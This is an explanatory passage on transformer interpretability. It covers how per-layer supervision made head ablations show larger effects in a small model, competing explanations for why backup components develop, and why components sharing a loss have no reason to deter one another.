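How training assigns credit may affect how visible failures are later. Standard training calculates the loss only from the final layer's prediction. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) also trained each earlier layer of a small model to predict the next token, and added its errors to the loss. Removing certain heads then lowered the probability of correct capitalisation by 11.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 in an otherwise identical model trained the standard way. This test had only eight examples,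 though two other tests also showed larger effects in the model with per-layer predictions. One possible explanation is that this training penalises an earlier layer's errors even if later layers would correct them.

Researchers don't yet know why backups develop. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that updates sometimes break components during training, which would favour networks that still work without those components.

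None of these explanations requires components to deter one another. Unlike Wolitzky's partners, components that share a loss have no incentive to shirk, and punishing one by making the output worse would raise the loss for all of them. In an ordinary language model, better monitoring could help later components correct mistakes, but there is no known defection for it to prevent.
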